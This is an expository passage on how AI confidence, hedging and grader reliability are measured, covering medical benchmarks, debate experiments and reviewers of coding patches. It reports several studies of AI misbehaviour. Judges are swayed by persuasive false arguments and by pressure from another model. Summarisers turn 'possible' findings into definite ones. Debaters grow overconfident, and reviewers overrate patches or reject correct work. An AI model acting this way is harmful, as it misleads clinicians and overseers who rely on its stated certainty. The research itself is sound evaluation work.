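HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, corrects scores for length. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases in which a model must write the next reply in a conversation with a clinician. *KMed-31B Technical Report* applies the same kind of correction to HealthBench Hard, which works out to 7.84 points per 1,000 characters. On that subset, KMed-31B wrote about 4,100 characters per answer, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference in length alone lowers KMed-31B's score by about 19 points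 relative to GPT-5.6 Sol, turning a small lead into a deficit of 16.

| Model, November 2026 | HealthBench Hard, length-adjusted | HealthBench Professional, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.2 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0 | 57.8 |
| KMed-31B | 25.3 | 43.1 |

These scores come from models answering without extended reasoning. They aren't comparable with earlier unadjusted scores, such as the 44.4 for Baichuan-M3 and 42.0 for GPT-5.2 on HealthBench Hard in *Baichuan-M3* (2026). A length penalty discourages all kinds of padding, but it penalizes useful hedges as much as useless ones.

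### Can the graders be trusted?

HealthBench includes 60,896 physician judgments for checking its grader. Each records whether a physician thought an answer met a particular criterion. Most answers had two physicians per criterion, and Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Disagreement was lowest for the hedging theme, at 19.2%, and highest for the context-seeking theme, at 30.0%.

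That agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree in only about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody has measured how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent.

GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Its macro F1 was 0.709. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that it marks as met. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "not met". A grader that marked everything as met would get about 0.44 on this mix of met and unmet criteria.

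Changing the grader can change the scores considerably. Wang and colleagues regraded several models' answers with GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score rose from 5.2 to 10.6, while Baichuan-M2's fell from 34.5 to 29.4. On a separate set of about 2,400 criteria, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with GPT-4.1 at a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller grader, had a kappa of 0.24. A difference of a few points between models therefore means little unless the same grader scored both.

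Those comparisons cover every kind of criterion. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine models as graders on 14 tasks, including judging how much an answer to a political question hedged. Asking again, or making trivial changes to the prompt, altered an average of 2% to 9% of a model's verdicts across all the tasks. The researchers then argued with the graders for up to ten turns. This is how often the graders changed their verdicts on hedging, where a change on the five-point scale had to be at least two points:

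| Pressure on the grader | Yes-or-no verdict | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 12% | 13% |
| A counterargument | 30% | 11% |
| An appeal to expert authority | 39% | 16% |
| A false claim that other reviewers disagree | 54% | 32% |
| Another model adapting its arguments | 64% | 72% |

Averaged over all types of pressure, GPT-5.2 kept 89% of its yes-or-no verdicts on hedging and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 13%. The researchers had chosen borderline items, which probably made the verdicts change more often, and none of the tasks was medical. The political questions had no correct verdicts, so changes on those questions could have been improvements. On the five datasets with correct labels, however, 56% to 63% of changes under scripted pressure were for the worse, as were 70% of those that the adapting model caused.

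A benchmark grader such as GPT-4.1 works alone, so the relevant figures for HealthBench are the low rates of changed verdicts when a question is repeated. The judge in a critic-and-defender system has to process arguments, so the rates under pressure are a concern. A simple check is to ask several models for a verdict before any argument starts, because in the Meta study, verdicts were most likely to change later on items where the nine graders initially disagreed.

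### Marking down the generic hedge

HealthBench's general criterion about appropriate hedging doesn't define degrees of quality. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, propose a scale that does. Its five levels for expressed uncertainty are, in shortened form:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | False certainty about something ambiguous |
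| 2 | A generic hedge, such as advice to consult a doctor |
| 3 | Names the source of the doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray |
| 4 | Matches confidence to the evidence and separates what is known from what isn't |
| 5 | Also grades conclusions as established, probable, possible or unresolved, explains the doubt, and suggests a way to reduce it where relevant |

In the earlier example of a drug in pregnancy, advice to "ask a specialist" would score 2, while "evidence on the first trimester is limited" would score at least 3. DR. INFO's reply about the headache falls between the two. It cites limited information as the reason for its hedge but doesn't specify which details would help, such as how suddenly the pain began.

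Other parts of the rubric cover how a model revises a diagnosis when new evidence arrives and whether it asks for missing information. A model that fails to ask for something essential can score at most 2 for information seeking, however many other questions it asks. This cap keeps good content from making up for a serious omission, as it can in HealthBench.

The uncertainty scale describes too little doubt better than too much. Its lowest score is for false certainty, but no level describes an answer that hedges something well established. Such an answer would still fail the requirement at level 4. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether two clinicians would give the same answer the same score, and they point out that a score for one case can't establish calibration.

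*Script concordance tests*, a format from medical education, present a short case, a possible diagnosis and a new finding. The person or model rates how much the finding raises or lowers the likelihood of the diagnosis, usually on a scale from −2 to +2, and earns credit according to how many experienced clinicians chose the same number. Hippo Education's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*, a blog post for clinicians, describes research in which models trained to reason rarely chose 0, the answer for a finding that doesn't change the likelihood.

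A judge with this tendency would adjust its confidence after every objection, including irrelevant ones. These tests therefore measure a skill the judge needs, but they don't involve writing hedges. They also use the opinion of a panel of clinicians as the reference, so a model loses credit for disagreeing with the panel even when the panel is wrong.

### Preserving "possible" and "definite"

Even if a judge chooses the right level of doubt, the model that writes the final answer may not preserve it. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested this with 1,200 hospital documents, using rules to extract 9,184 pairs of a medical finding and the words that express its certainty. The pairs were sorted into five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, indeterminate, and something to check. Three models then summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language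 for a patient.

With ordinary instructions, the models included 33% to 55% of the findings in the new text. They kept the original level of certainty for only 34% to 46% of the included findings. For another 38% to 45%, they dropped the qualifying words and stated the finding as definite, for example by turning "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia". They made findings less certain in no more than about 2% of cases.

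With an instruction to preserve uncertain statements, the share of findings that kept their level of certainty rose by 7 to 19 percentage points, but the best result was still only 63%. Rewriting for patients caused more distortion than summarising for clinicians, and patients are less able to notice it. Scores on a standard measure of text similarity were around 82% in every condition, so they would not have revealed the problem.

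Misunderstanding the words was not the models' main difficulty. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash a sentence and asked for the level of certainty, it was right 78% of the time. It did worst on "possible", which is easy to confuse with the levels on either side.

The exact rates deserve some caution. Two reviewers judged about 82% of a sample of the extracted pairs correct. More than a third of all the pairs were firm denials such as "no pneumonia", so the results combine lost negations with lost expressions of doubt. The benchmark also measures faithfulness to the original document, not whether its author was right to be unsure.

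For a system with a critic and a defender, this suggests comparing the final answer with the judge's rulings claim by claim. Even if the critic and defender did their work perfectly, the answer could still be overconfident if the writer turned the judge's "possible" into a plain statement.

### Turning words into probabilities

Some prompts give each hedge a fixed probability, which ignores context and differences in how readers interpret the same phrase. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) had three small models read each answer three times and estimate how likely it sounded to be correct. They then fitted a beta distribution to the nine estimates. This is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is the average confidence that readers perceive, and $\alpha+\beta$ is larger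 when their estimates agree more closely.

The researchers calculated ECE from these distributions. They also introduced a score for single answers, called *faithfulness divergence*, which measures how surprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer was right:

$$\mathrm{FD} = (\alpha+\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(S^{*}\,\|\,S)$$

Here $S$ is the original distribution, and $S^*$ is the distribution after adding 1 to $\alpha$ if the answer was right or to $\beta$ if it was wrong. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. Suppose an answer sounds 90% certain and readers largely agree ($\alpha=9$, $\beta=1$). FD is 0.05 if the answer is right and 3.7 if it is wrong. If readers average 90% but disagree more ($\alpha=0.9$, $\beta=0.1$), FD for a wrong answer is 1.5. FD therefore penalizes a clearly confident error more than an ambiguously worded one.

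Yeh and colleagues used these measures to evaluate a way of correcting hedges. They fitted Platt scaling to marked answers, looked up phrases that matched each corrected probability, and had a model rewrite the answer with them. They tested the method on answers from five open models to three general question sets. When the probability came from agreement among 20 sampled answers, ECE fell by an average of 45% to 59%, depending on the question set. Simply telling the models to hedge did worse on both ECE and faithfulness divergence.

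The improvement in ECE doesn't show that hedges moved to the wrong answers. ECE still fell by 38% to 43% with only the confidence expressed in the original wording. Platt scaling could produce most of that gain without separating right answers from wrong ones any better. The three models that scored the finished answers had also scored the phrases in the lookup list, which gave the method an advantage that might not carry over to human readers.

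### Do hedges predict errors?

A direct test is to collect answers and check whether the hedged ones are wrong more often. *MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) did this with questions about MRI physics and the operation of GE's scanners. Four models each answered 1,365 questions without multiple-choice options. Accuracy ranged from 37% for Llama 3.3 70B to 61% for Claude Opus 4.6, so roughly 2,500 of the 5,460 answers were wrong.

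Hedging language predicted errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 for every model. Grading mistakes are unlikely to explain this. The grader, a version of Grok, agreed with a human on 122 of 136 answers, and it was too strict in 13 of the 14 disagreements.

Models could produce this result either by hedging right and wrong answers equally often or by hardly ever hedging. If 5% of wrong answers and no right ones contained a hedge, every hedge would mark an error, but AUROC would be only 0.525 because nearly all the answers would tie. Radau doesn't report how often the models hedged or how the analysis detected hedges. In either case, a reader couldn't rely on hedges to find most errors. But a model that hedges at random needs to get better at identifying doubtful answers, while one that seldom hedges may only need to express uncertainty it already has.

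### Hedging the wrong claim

None of these measures fully shows whether the hedge falls on the claim that is wrong, which matters most for a critic and a defender. In the pregnancy example, the judge upheld the objection about missing first-trimester trials and dismissed the one about the dose. Suppose one system writes that the dose is within the licence but evidence on the first trimester is limited. Another writes that the drug is safe throughout pregnancy but studies have not settled the dose. Both answers contain one specific hedge, but only the first answer puts it on the right claim.

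| Measure | Would it tell the two answers apart? |
|---|---|
| HealthBench | Yes, if a physician wrote a criterion about first-trimester evidence. A general criterion about hedging leaves it to the grader. |
| Five-level rubric | Only if the clinician's notes for the case identify the missing trials. Both answers name a source of doubt. |
| Preservation of certainty | Yes, if the comparison is with the judge's rulings and those are correct. |
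| Perceived probability | Not reliably, because the whole answer gets one distribution. |
| Presence of hedges, as a predictor of errors | No. Both answers contain a hedge. |

A suitable test would divide each answer into claims, as Du and colleagues do, and mark each claim as right or wrong. If a share $h_w$ of the wrong claims and a share $h_r$ of the right ones are hedged, AUROC is $(1+h_w-h_r)/2$, as with standing objections. Suppose each answer has four claims, exactly one of them wrong. A system that hedges only the wrong claim scores 1. A system that hedges one claim at random hedges about 25% of both the wrong and the right claims, so it scores about 0.5. Counting hedges per answer would not distinguish the two systems, because both hedge once in every answer.

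This kind of marking is expensive because someone with medical knowledge has to check four claims instead of one answer. Physicians often disagree about a single HealthBench criterion, so many claims would need more than one expert.

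## Debating models that grew more confident as they argued

Measuring calibration usually requires someone to mark the answers, but a debate with one winner can reveal overconfidence without this step, because the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. If both debaters put their own chances at 80%, their combined estimate is 60 points too high, whoever wins. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, applied this test to ten language models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

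### Sixty debates with one winner each

The models debated six policy motions adapted from a schools' debating championship, such as a proposal for a single carbon market across the G20 countries. Each debater was assigned a side and gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. Both sides wrote each round's speeches at the same time, so a debater could read its opponent's earlier speeches but not the current one. After each speech, the debater privately bet between 0 and 100 on winning and wrote down its reasons. Each debater acted as both critic and defender, and no judge took part until the debate was over.

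The average bet rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% at the close. Both sides finished above 50% in all 60 debates, and above 75% in 37 of them. Nine of the ten models became significantly more confident. Gemma 3 27B's confidence rose the most, from 67.5% to 88.3%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's stayed at about 65%.

Prasad and Nguyen call it mathematically impossible for both sides to have such high chances of winning, which is slightly too strong for a single debate. Each debater had just written a speech that its opponent hadn't seen, and debaters with different information can both have good reason to expect to win. This doesn't explain the averages as easily, because every debate has one winner and one loser, so well-calibrated debaters would average 50% over the whole set. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between overall confidence and accuracy,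 so it was at least 0.33 at the close.

### Debating a copy

A model might bet high because it expects to be better than its opponent. To rule this out, Prasad and Nguyen ran three more sets of 60 debates in which each model faced a copy of itself and was told so.

| Opponent | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Both above 50% at the close | Both above 75% at the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 100% | 62% |
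| A copy | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 95% | 35% |
| A copy, with a statement that the odds are exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 62% | 0% |
| A copy, with public bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 93% | 33% |

The 50% column adds up categories that the paper lists separately. The total for all 240 debates is 87.5%. The paper's text gives 61.7%, which leaves out debates where one side was between 51% and 75% and the other was higher.

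Telling the models the odds had the largest effect, though their average confidence still rose by seven points. About half of that rise came from two models that started below 50%. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 36% to 54%, and Qwen-Max from 43% to 62%. Two others, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, started and finished at 50%. These results are therefore weaker evidence of growing overconfidence than the average rise suggests.

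The condition with public bets is harder to interpret because its printed prompt also states that the odds are exactly 50%, while the paper describes the odds as only implied. If the models received that prompt, the statement didn't reliably keep their confidence at 50%.

### Are the bets really probabilities?

According to the appendix, a winning debater received the amount it had bet plus its opponent's bet, and a losing debater forfeited its own. If a debater bets $b$, its opponent bets $o$ and its chance of winning is $p$, its expected gain is

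$$p(b+o) - (1-p)b = (2p-1)b + po$$

The best bet is therefore 100 whenever $p$ is above 0.5 and 0 whenever it is below, so a debater that thought its chances were 55% should bet the full 100. (If the winner gets back only its own stake and the opponent's, the best bet is always 0.) The Brier score avoids this problem because a forecaster minimises its expected score by stating the probability it actually believes.

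At least one debater did reason this way, expecting its copy to bet high and deciding to bet the maximum for the largest payout. But this was probably not the main cause of the high figures. A grader model compared the bets with the debaters' private reasoning. In debates between different models, it found that 94% of bets matched the reasoning and 3% were too high. In debates between copies of the same model, 10% to 12% were too high.

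### What the bets say about a defender

These results strengthen the case against letting the defender set the final confidence. On average, the debaters became surer of winning as they read their opponents' objections, so a system that relied on the defender's stated confidence could become more confident simply because a debate took place.

The experiment can't show how a defender's confidence relates to the truth, because the motions had no known right answers and the debaters were estimating their chances of winning, which depend on skill in argument as well as on being right. It also can't show whether losing debaters were less sure than winning ones. If they were, recalibration could turn the inflated bets into useful probabilities. Prasad and Nguyen tried to pick winners with a jury of six AI judges but didn't rely on its verdicts, which were unanimous in only 38% of debates and favored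 the side opposing the motion in 72%.

The researchers also tried to make debaters more cautious by prompting models that faced a copy of themselves to consider why the opponent might win. Average confidence then rose by only 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, compared with 11 points without the prompt. The final figure was still about 20 points above the 50% expected between equal opponents. Telling the models that they faced a highly skilled debater worked less well, as confidence rose from 63.9% to 70.6%.

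The debaters' confidence may have escalated because they kept rereading their own speeches. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it. The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them relative to advice that agreed. A model could therefore hold too firmly to its answer when it has a side to defend, yet concede too quickly when it is free to change its answer. A system could reduce the first problem by asking a fresh copy of the model for the confidence figure, without revealing which side the original had argued.

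Token probabilities might be more informative than the defender's stated confidence. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini argue for an essay's score as a "Constructor" and criticise that argument as an "Auditor". Another model flagged responses with severe faults, such as invented evidence. Token-based confidence separated flagged responses from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80 for the Constructor and 0.63 for the Auditor. Both figures are probably inflated, because the researchers tried many token statistics and reported the best. They also measure how well confidence detects faulty reasoning, not incorrect essay scores.

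### Debates on questions with right answers

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that confidence rose more in debates that ended with a wrong answer than in those that ended with a right one. They tested open models on tasks that included medical questions, finance and coding. Groups of agents exchanged answers over several rounds, usually without a fixed critic or defender. Confidence rose by 5.5 points when the final answer was right and by 10.5 points when it was wrong, finishing near 90% in the latter case.

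Discussion therefore cut about five points from any lead in confidence that right answers had over wrong ones. Some of this may be a ceiling effect, since agents that start out right may also start out more confident and have less room to rise. But agents may also have treated agreement as evidence. Pitre and colleagues found that agents settled on an answer too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, while reasoning errors were equally common in both.

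Some of the added confidence was justified in *CRAwDAD*, where models debated questions about cause and effect. Over 10,112 questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 87.5% and Qwen3's from 84.2% to 89.4%. Models that changed their answer often became more confident in the new one. Debate also corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence. Unlike the policy debaters, these models could abandon their first answer, so the result may not apply to a defender told to support a draft.

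The models that Prasad and Nguyen tested are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked the confidence of three more recent models as they built on their own answers over five turns. The researchers had predicted that confidence would rise, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less confident, falling from about 87% to 78% on open-ended questions. On factual and technical questions, all three models were already close to 100%, which left little room for a rise. The models also had no opponent, so the study did not repeat the debate experiment.

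### When the judge is confidently wrong

A judge can correct for an overconfident defender, unless the defender persuades it. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One agent explained the correct answer in neutral terms. Another defended a false one forcefully and without admitting doubt, for example by insisting that sharks can't get cancer. Neither agent could reply to the other, and a third copy of the same model then chose between their answers.

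The *persuasion override rate* (POR) is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. The *confidence-weighted persuasion override rate* (CW-POR) gives more weight to verdicts that the judge is sure of. If $c_i$ is the judge's confidence on question $i$, and $e_i$ is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, then

$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_i e_i c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

To calculate $c_i$, Agarwal and Khanna divided the judge's rating of its own confidence, from 1 to 5, by 5. They then multiplied the result by the probability the model gave to its preferred answer when they compared only "Answer A" and "Answer B". A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

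The measure is easiest to understand next to the unweighted rate. CW-POR equals POR multiplied by the judge's average confidence when wrong and divided by its average confidence overall. Here are four imaginary judges, each wrong on three questions out of ten:

| Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | POR | CW-POR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
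| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

A CW-POR below POR means the judge is less sure of its errors than of its other verdicts. Halving every confidence figure leaves CW-POR unchanged, as the first two rows show, so it doesn't measure calibration. CW-POR can also be low because the judge makes few errors, so one should always report both rates.

Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using word limits for each argument that ranged from 30 to 300. Most models had their lowest CW-POR with limits of 90 to 120 words. Very short explanations may leave out what the judge needs, while long ones give the persuasive agent more space to make its case. Most models also had a higher CW-POR on ordinary questions than on those designed to mislead. Judges usually reported lower confidence when they were wrong, but Phi-4, one of the two largest models,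 stayed fairly confident even then.

The contest favoured the false answer, because only its defender was allowed to be persuasive. The experiment also didn't test a judge that saw the two answers without arguments. TruthfulQA's false answers are popular misconceptions, so a judge might already have believed some of them.

People can be persuaded into false confidence too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar technologies before and after hearing from Claude Opus 4.5. When one copy of the model argued for one answer, people's average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, but their accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. Their confidence was more informative after two copies debated. People were right in 74% of the judgments they made with at least 75% confidence, compared with 61% of all judgments.

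A judge's overconfidence can cancel out the benefit of a debate. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and gives every answer 70% confidence. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.21. A critic and a defender then help the judge correct five errors, but the judge gives every answer 90% confidence. The Brier score is 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.21, the same as before, and ECE rises to 0.15.

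The effect on users could be worse. A clinic that has a doctor check every answer below 80% confidence would have checked all 100 answers before the exchange but would check none after it, even though 25 are wrong.

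## A fault-finding reviewer judging whether coding agents succeeded

Unlike a policy debate, a change to a program can be marked right or wrong by running hidden tests. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used such tests in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* to find out whether telling a reviewer to look for bugs makes its confidence more accurate. The reviewer was both critic and judge, and no defender answered its objections before it gave its estimate.

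### Estimates before, during and after the work

The study used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents make changes to real software projects. The changes average 107 lines across about four files. Agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 35%, 22% and 27% of the tasks, respectively. A second agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success. It could read the project's files but not see the test results.

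Before the coding agent started, this second agent saw only the task and the project. While the coding agent worked, the second agent saw the steps so far and gave estimates at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. Afterwards, it saw the finished *patch* (the proposed changes). An ordinary reviewer estimated the chance that the patch was correct. A bug-hunting reviewer of the same patch had to look for edge cases, failure modes and gaps before giving its estimate.

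Seeing the patch did not clearly help the ordinary reviewer. Its AUROC (discrimination) was slightly lower than that of the estimates made before the work, at 0.58 against 0.62 for GPT, 0.51 against 0.53 for Gemini and 0.55 against 0.64 for Claude. None of these differences was statistically significant. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the early estimate was 45% because the agent doubted that it could find the exact name of a setting. After seeing a plausible patch, the ordinary reviewer estimated an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

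*Beyond Calibration* (2026) found the reverse on question answering, where a model's confidence was usually more accurate after it had answered than before. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79. A model may learn more about a problem's difficulty by working through it than by reading someone else's finished solution.

### What the bug hunt changed

One task required a missing identifier to appear in the search results of OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The agent's patch added one line, which matched the way the program handled similar identifiers, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further and found that a later function would still leave the identifier out. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

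The bug hunt does not always find the fault. For another failed patch, the ordinary reviewer's estimate was 92% and the bug-hunting reviewer's was 85%, with "minor concerns" that it thought would not affect the main use. These are the averages over all 100 tasks:

| Model and success rate | Reviewer | Average estimate | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Ordinary | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
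| | Bug-hunting | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Ordinary | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| | Bug-hunting | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Ordinary | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| | Bug-hunting | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

The bug hunt lowered ECE (calibration error) by 0.12 or 0.13 for all three models. It raised AUROC for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT.

Kaddour and colleagues describe the bug-hunting reviewer as the best calibrated of their methods, but some estimates made during the work had a lower ECE. GPT's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 67% a quarter of the way through to 47% at three quarters, where its ECE was 0.19. Claude's ECE was also 0.19 at the halfway point. The decline was almost useless for spotting failures, with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.52, because the estimates fell about as much when the work was going well as when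 it was going badly.

### Testing for a uniform shift

Kaddour and colleagues' central test was whether the bug-hunting reviewer lowered confidence more on failed patches than on successful ones. For each patch, they measured the fall in confidence by subtracting the bug-hunting reviewer's estimate from the ordinary reviewer's. Let $D_F$ be the average fall on failed patches and $D_S$ the average fall on successful ones. In a uniform shift, $D_F = D_S$. A selective shift lowers confidence more on failed patches, which widens the gap in average confidence between successful and failed patches by $D_F - D_S$.

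| Model | Fall on successful patches | Fall on failed patches | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 1 point | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 13 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 8 points | 0.09 |

The bug hunt lowered GPT's confidence in all patches about equally, with no sign that it had identified which ones were wrong. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that the critic added real information for Gemini and Claude. The results point that way, but neither difference reaches the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the two models had only 22 and 27 successful patches.

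A larger fall in confidence on failed patches also does not by itself show that a critic added information. Suppose a formula leaves estimates of 90% unchanged and lowers every 70% to 40%. If a larger share of the failed patches started at 70%, average confidence falls further on failures, even though the formula uses only the original estimates and keeps the patches in the same order. AUROC has to rise as well, as it did for Gemini and Claude.

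### Would recalibration have done the same?

Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which adjusts confidence scores to fit known outcomes, to the ordinary GPT reviewer's estimates. Their ECE fell to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting reviewer. The bug-hunting reviewer also cost more, at $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23 for the ordinary one. The 0.01 may understate the error because the paper doesn't describe using separate tasks to fit the formula. The ordinary reviewer's AUROC was only 0.58, so the formula probably gave most patches an estimate close to the 35% success rate.

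A reviewer that gave every patch the model's overall success rate would have done better than the bug-hunting reviewer. Its Brier scores would have been 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, compared with the bug-hunting reviewer's 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. Whatever Gemini and Claude learned about individual patches, their estimates were too high to use without recalibration.

Recalibrating the original confidence scores might therefore improve calibration as much as adding a critic does. A fair test recalibrates the scores with and without the critic on one set of tasks and compares them on another. Comparing methods without recalibration can also lead to choosing the wrong one. Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of two estimates, one from before the work and one from the ordinary reviewer. This gave the best AUROC for GPT (0.68) and Claude (0.65) but also their worst ECE. Recalibration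 could improve the ECE without lowering the AUROC.

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, made this kind of comparison for pairs of open models that debated by exchanging their reasoning once, with no critic, defender or judge. They recalibrated each system's final confidence on one set of questions and tested it on another. With confidence based on token probabilities, debate had a worse Brier score than a single model on three of five question sets and a better one on the other two. One of those two was a set of college-level exam questions, where debate improved the score from 0.242 to 0.227.

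Recalibration also did better than prompting on questions about medical images. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found that Platt scaling cut the ECE of stated confidence on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.042, averaged over models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A prompt asking for several candidate answers with probabilities reduced it only to 0.356. Platt scaling can't raise AUROC, but adding a separate signal of whether the answer depended on the image raised it by an average of 5 points. A useful critic should likewise provide evidence that the stated confidence doesn't already contain.

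Recalibration needs marked answers. In *BAS* (2026), it cut ECE on factual questions from 60–90% to low single digits, and relatively small sets of marked answers were enough for most of that gain. A critic that finds real faults might keep working on unfamiliar tasks where a fitted formula fails, but Kaddour and colleagues did not test this.

### Agreement between the three models

The bug hunt also made the models disagree more. Kaddour and colleagues counted any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. In estimates made before the work, all three models made the same prediction for 87% of tasks, and 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models reviewed the work for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those predictions were correct. The share of all tasks on which the models agreed and were wrong fell from about 76% to 27%, while the share on which they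 agreed and were right rose from 11% to 17%.

The researchers call this productive disagreement, but the first set of estimates came from agents that had not seen a patch, so the comparison changes two things at once. Lowering every estimate by the same amount could also produce much of the effect. This would push some estimates below 50% and leave others above it, which reduces agreement, and predictions of failure are usually right when most patches fail.

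### Faulty tests and rising success rates

Some of the failures may not have been real. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have tests that check for details missing from the instructions, so working patches can fail, while others have tests that incomplete patches can pass.

This probably doesn't fully explain the ordinary reviewers' overconfidence. If 30 of the 100 sampled tasks were broken and every one had turned a success into a failure, the true success rates would be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. The ordinary reviewers' average estimates would still be too high, but the bug-hunting reviewers for GPT and Claude would be slightly underconfident.

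The low success rates are also out of date. OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the GPT reviewers gave the same estimates to an agent that succeeded 80% of the time, the ordinary reviewer's estimates would be too low by 7 points on average and the bug-hunting reviewer's by 19. The bug-hunting reviewer's uniformly lower estimates, which improved calibration in this experiment, would then worsen it.

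### The same test for pass-or-fail verdicts

Many reviewers only accept or reject work, so the equivalent of a uniform shift is rejecting more of everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used signal detection theory to measure separately how well a reviewer tells good work from bad and how much evidence it needs before rejecting. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. When each recommendation came with a longer account of the checks supposedly made, the most susceptible model rejected 96% of correct recommendations, up from 58%. Across the five models, error detection was already above 99%, so it had almost no room to improve.

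Extra scrutiny had different effects in two studies of code review. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three current Claude models, all able to run code, as reviewers of 90 patches, 55 of them wrong, at different effort settings. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), older models judged short programs without running them. Under one prompt they gave only a verdict, and under another they also had to give an explanation and a fix if the verdict was no. The AUROC figures below treat acceptance as high confidence and rejection as low.

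| Change | Extra wrong work rejected | Extra correct work rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low to high effort | 12 of 55 | 0 of 35 | 0.64 to 0.74 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low to medium effort | 8 of 55 | 5 of 35 | 0.58 to 0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, medium to high effort | 7 of 55 | 3 fewer | 0.58 to 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, verdict alone to verdict, explanation and fix | 4 of 164 | 77 of 164 | 0.86 to 0.63 |

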